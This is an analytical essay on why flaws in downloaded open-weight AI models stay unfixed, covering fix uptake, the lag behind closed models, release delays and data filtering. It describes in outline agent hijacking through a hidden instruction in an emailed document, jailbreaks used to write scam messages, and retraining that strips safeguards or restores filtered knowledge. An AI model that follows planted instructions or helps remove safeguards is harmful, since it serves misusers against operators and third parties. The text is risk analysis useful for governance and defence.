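Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can no longer change that copy. How much harm follows depends partly on whether the person running the copy wants it fixed.

### Whom the flaw harms

A small company might use an open-weight model as an assistant for reading email. In an attack called agent hijacking, someone sends a document with a hidden instruction to forward the company's invoices, and the assistant follows it. Because the operator is the victim, the company has good reason to install a version that resists the attack if the developer publishes one. It may still install it late or never, like many of the web-server operators Rescorla followed, so the uptake curves for ordinary software apply.

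An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that hidden-instruction attacks became less successful during 2025, but that skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of success is about 7%.

Many operators run a version of a model that somebody has adapted for a particular use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the three most common kinds of adaptation accounted for 41% of the downloads it studied from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A fix to the original model does not reach these versions until somebody adapts the fixed model in the same way. Nappa and colleagues found the same problem with Flash, where updating the browser plugin left Adobe Air's copy unfixed.

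Now suppose that the operator is a fraudster and the flaw is a jailbreak that makes the model write scam messages. The fraudster wants the jailbreak to work, and its victims are other people, so uptake of a fix among such operators is zero however quickly the developer writes one. In the CERT/CC model, this is the case where nobody deploys the fix, so it has no chance of arriving before the attacks. The fraudster may not need a jailbreak, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

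CAISI, the US testing center, assesses the two kinds of flaw separately. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to NIST, the model appeared to resist agent hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but its safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks. A business choosing an assistant has its own reasons to care about hijacking, while help with cyberattacks mostly harms people who have no say in which model the attacker runs.

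A company that serves an open-weight model to the public is a mixed case because it decides what to install, its customers decide what to ask for, and strangers may suffer the harm. The company has no direct reason to fix a jailbreak, but it may worry about the law or its reputation, and it can filter requests as any hosted provider can. Other companies make money by leaving safeguards out. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) surveys models whose safeguards were deliberately removed. It describes Venice.ai, which commissioned such a model and sells access to several, one of them for $0.20 per million input tokens. A host like this chooses not to install safety fixes, so uptake there is zero, even if nobody who works there means any harm.

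Some flaws harm both the operator and others. For example, a hijacked assistant might send malware to everyone in its operator's address book. The operator will want the fix, but perhaps less urgently than those contacts would like.

### The argument that the window never closes

For flaws that let an operator harm others, the argument runs as follows:

1. Harm keeps growing as long as misusers have exploitable copies.
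2. Only the operator of a downloaded copy can change it.
3. An operator who wants harmful help will not install a fix that prevents it.
4. Misusers therefore keep their exploitable copies, and the window of exposure never closes.

The evidence that only operators can change their copies is strong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI undid its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 that people were downloading from Hugging Face over three million times a month.

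A website can stop offering a model, but this has limited effect. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, however, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with their safeguards removed, and many remained in November. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models of this kind published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, usually in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers. One account that had supplied 11% of the repackaged copies has since disappeared from the site with all its models. Such removals do not affect copies on other accounts, other sites or users' own machines.

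People also produce altered models quickly. Before November 2025, they published about 89 new ones a month. After an automated tool appeared, the rate rose to about 338. One producer covered 72 model families in 79 days. These figures don't measure the delay between a model's release and its first altered copy, but they suggest that the delay is now short for popular models.

The number of altered models depends on how researchers count them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, over three times the number of originals that 10a Labs counted. If 10a Labs had included repackaged copies, merged models and datasets, its count would have been 12,360.

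Removing a safeguard doesn't prove bad intent. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on altered models and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions legitimate uses in security research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. It also explains that nobody has good figures on misuse because people run the models offline on their own computers, where the developer can't see their prompts.

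The claim that harm keeps growing is easier to dispute, because exposure leads to harm only if misusers keep using their copies and the copies let them do something they otherwise couldn't. If no one takes up the fix, Lohn and Jackson's exploit curve gives 243 exposure-days in the first year, and the total has no upper limit, but the harm could still be small.

### Hosts, newer models and outside fixes

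Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company without downloading them, so a host that filters requests could stop much of the misuse. Suppose 90% of misuse goes through hosts that fix a new jailbreak in one day, and the other 10% happens on private copies that nobody fixes. If the jailbreak works from day zero, the first-year average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 365, or about 37 exposure-days, compared with 365 if all misuse happened on private copies.

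A blocked customer can still switch to a private copy or to a host like Venice.ai, which weakens this reply. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 43% mentioned a popular service for downloading models to run on one's own computer. All of these applications were built on altered models, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary users, but it suggests that people who want a model without safeguards often run it themselves.

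Hardware limits who can run the largest models. About 41% of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, has 320 billion parameters and needs far more powerful machines. Hosts therefore have the most influence over the models that could do the most damage, at least until such machines become cheap.

Newer models may also draw users away from old ones, much as replacing worn-out computers removed old flaws. This works for people who want the best assistant. A misuser is choosing between an old model without safeguards and a new one with them, and may keep both. If the new model also has open weights, the misuser can remove its safeguards too and end up with a more capable tool. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, adds that some abilities stay dangerous as a model ages. For example, help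 with a biological weapon could be as deadly in 2035 as it is today.

Outsiders can write fixes for open-weight models, which is an advantage over hosted ones. They can study the weights, retrain the model or build a filter for it without asking the developer. The French company Mistral has released a small open-weight filter, Shieldstral, that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such work makes fixes available sooner, but it helps only where operators choose to use them.

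### What an open model adds to existing means

An altered model that only gives people information they could easily find elsewhere does little harm, even if no one can fix it. OpenAI used this reasoning when it decided to release gpt-oss. It gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities compared with existing technology, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after the release (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

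To estimate the worst case, the researchers trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology or in hacking, and compared the results with other models. They assumed the attacker was an expert group with a computing budget of at least $1 million. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, an OpenAI hosted model, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

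In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered gpt-oss model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model at the time. The researchers had not trained the rival open models for misuse, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, ran most of the tests itself, but it published enough of its method for others to dispute it.

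Judging each release only against earlier ones can hide a large cumulative improvement. If every new open-weight model is 3 points better than the last, no single release looks important, but ten of them add up to 30 points. A developer can reply that rivals would have released similar models anyway, so holding one back achieves little. Both points can be true, in which case no developer alone controls how fast open-weight models improve.

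Jailbroken hosted models are also among the existing means. When the nonprofit FAR.AI tested two of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it turned up universal jailbreaks by the hundreds, according to The Next Web. A misuser who can get the same help from those models gains less from an open-weight copy. But the companies can still fix the jailbreaks, and a misuser would then gain more from the copy.

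### Time to adapt

Open-weight models usually reach a given level of ability some months after the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this lag as preparation time. Defenders can use the closed models to find and fix software flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them.

The size of the lag depends on the test. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one index of general ability and another of hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

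| Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| NIST | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| NIST | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
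| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The lag may be longer on private questions because some open-weight models have trained on the public ones, in which case the public tests overstate their ability. AISI put the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3 is longer than AISI's four months, but the two used different tests. Closed models made a large jump in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match that jump.

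Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new closed model reveals a flaw in common software on the day it comes out, and an open-weight model that can find the same flaw appears L days later. If the fix is ready at once and operators take M days on average to install it, the share of systems still unfixed when the open-weight model arrives is e^(−L/M). If writing the fix takes w days, L − w replaces L. The table uses the two uptake times from Lohn and Jackson's comparison and about 100 days for writing the fix, which is close to the time in the Zero Day Initiative's records.

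| Speed of defense | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix ready at once, mean uptake 29 days | 1.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Fix ready at once, mean uptake 144 days | 43% | 23% | 12% |
| Fix takes 100 days, mean uptake 144 days | 86% | 46% | 24% |

Four months is plenty of time if uptake of the fix is fast, but far too little if uptake is ordinary. With ordinary uptake, the share of unfixed systems more than triples when the lag shrinks from ten months to four.

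Harm can be limited even if the model's window never closes. Nobody fixes the misuser's copy, but operators keep fixing the systems it attacks, so the targets eventually run out and the total exposure is finite. In the calculation, with a mean uptake time of 144 days and a fix that was ready at once, the average system has about 62 exposure-days left if the open-weight model arrives after four months, and about 17 if it arrives after ten.

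The window of exposure never closes if some systems are never fixed. Adaptation may also be much slower outside software. A fix for a web server can reach millions of machines in a day, but nothing comparable protects people from a new disease, so a lag of a few months would help much less there. The model might also find flaws that defenders missed, and the lag would not have helped them prepare for those.

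### What release takes away

By releasing the weights, a developer gives up some controls immediately. It keeps others, but most of those do their work before the release.

| Control | Before release | After release, for downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes | Developer | Operator |
| Detecting misuse | Developer, if it hosts the model | Operator only |
| Banning accounts | Developer, if it hosts the model | There are no accounts |
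| Withdrawing the model | Developer | Impossible |
| Release date | Developer | Already past |
| Training data | Developer | Already chosen |
| Resistance to retraining | Developer | Already built in, for as long as it lasts |
| Testing altered versions | Can stop the release | Can only warn people |
| Optional filters | Developer | Operator can leave them off |
| Later versions | Developer | Operator can ignore them |

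The simplest control the developer keeps is the choice of release date. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai wrote on the *GLM-5.3* page at Hugging Face that this ability had developed faster than it expected. An AI governance researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai spent the two weeks testing the model with vetted security partners and then released it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

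A two-week delay is short compared with a lag of six or seven months. It lowers the number of unfixed systems by about 9% if operators take 144 days on average to install fixes, and by 38% if they take 29 days. A delay therefore helps more when operators install fixes quickly. It also lets the developer see how people use the model while there is still time to change plans. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access in stages for this reason.

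### How durable the built-in protections are

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has given the most durable protection so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. More than 91% of documents passed a keyword check. The strictest filter removed all the others, while a milder one used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in part of the collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

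The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored no better than guessing on one form of a test about the removed topics. The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back with about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text and up to 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within several hundred steps.

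A count of steps makes this sound stronger than it is. Each attack took about 17 hours on two specialized chips, which would cost roughly $100 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. The attacker in OpenAI's test of gpt-oss had at least 10,000 times as much to spend. The difficulty of finding good training data may hold a real attacker back, but Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much.

The experiment has other limits. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of GLM-5.3's size, and the tests measured knowledge of facts used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. The filtered models could still answer correctly when given a text that contained the answer. This matters less if a misuser could have found and understood the text without the model. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard that helped with this problem, but no combination they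 tried withstood every attack.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. The company filtered out some hazardous material and cut several collections of biological text by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as would be expected from its general ability. This is compatible with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove nearly all the documents on a subject, because a model can probably still learn a subject from half of them.

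Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works for whole fields of technical knowledge but not for simple tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Hacking is a hard case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so a model filtered until it can't attack a network may also be unable to protect one.

Developers can instead train a finished model to resist retraining. They often report that their methods withstand thousands of retraining steps, but Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance, promising. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier tests had found that it resisted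 retraining poorly and made the model less fluent.

### Testing a model that others will change

The developer of a hosted model tests the version it will run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the developer of an open-weight model has to consider the whole range of versions that other people might make. A good test result for the original is weak evidence about those versions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no one is required to test an altered version before using it. It contrasts this with hosted models that customers can retrain, where the company can detect misuse of the service and cut it off.

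Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for misuse. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and agreed that the retrained model did not reach the High level.

Even a thorough test reflects the training methods available at the time. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to further training, which more than doubled the model's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai was training its own model, but another group with enough skill and money could in principle do something similar to any model it has downloaded. A developer may therefore test its model in June and find it safe enough to release, but somebody may have made it much more dangerous by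 August.
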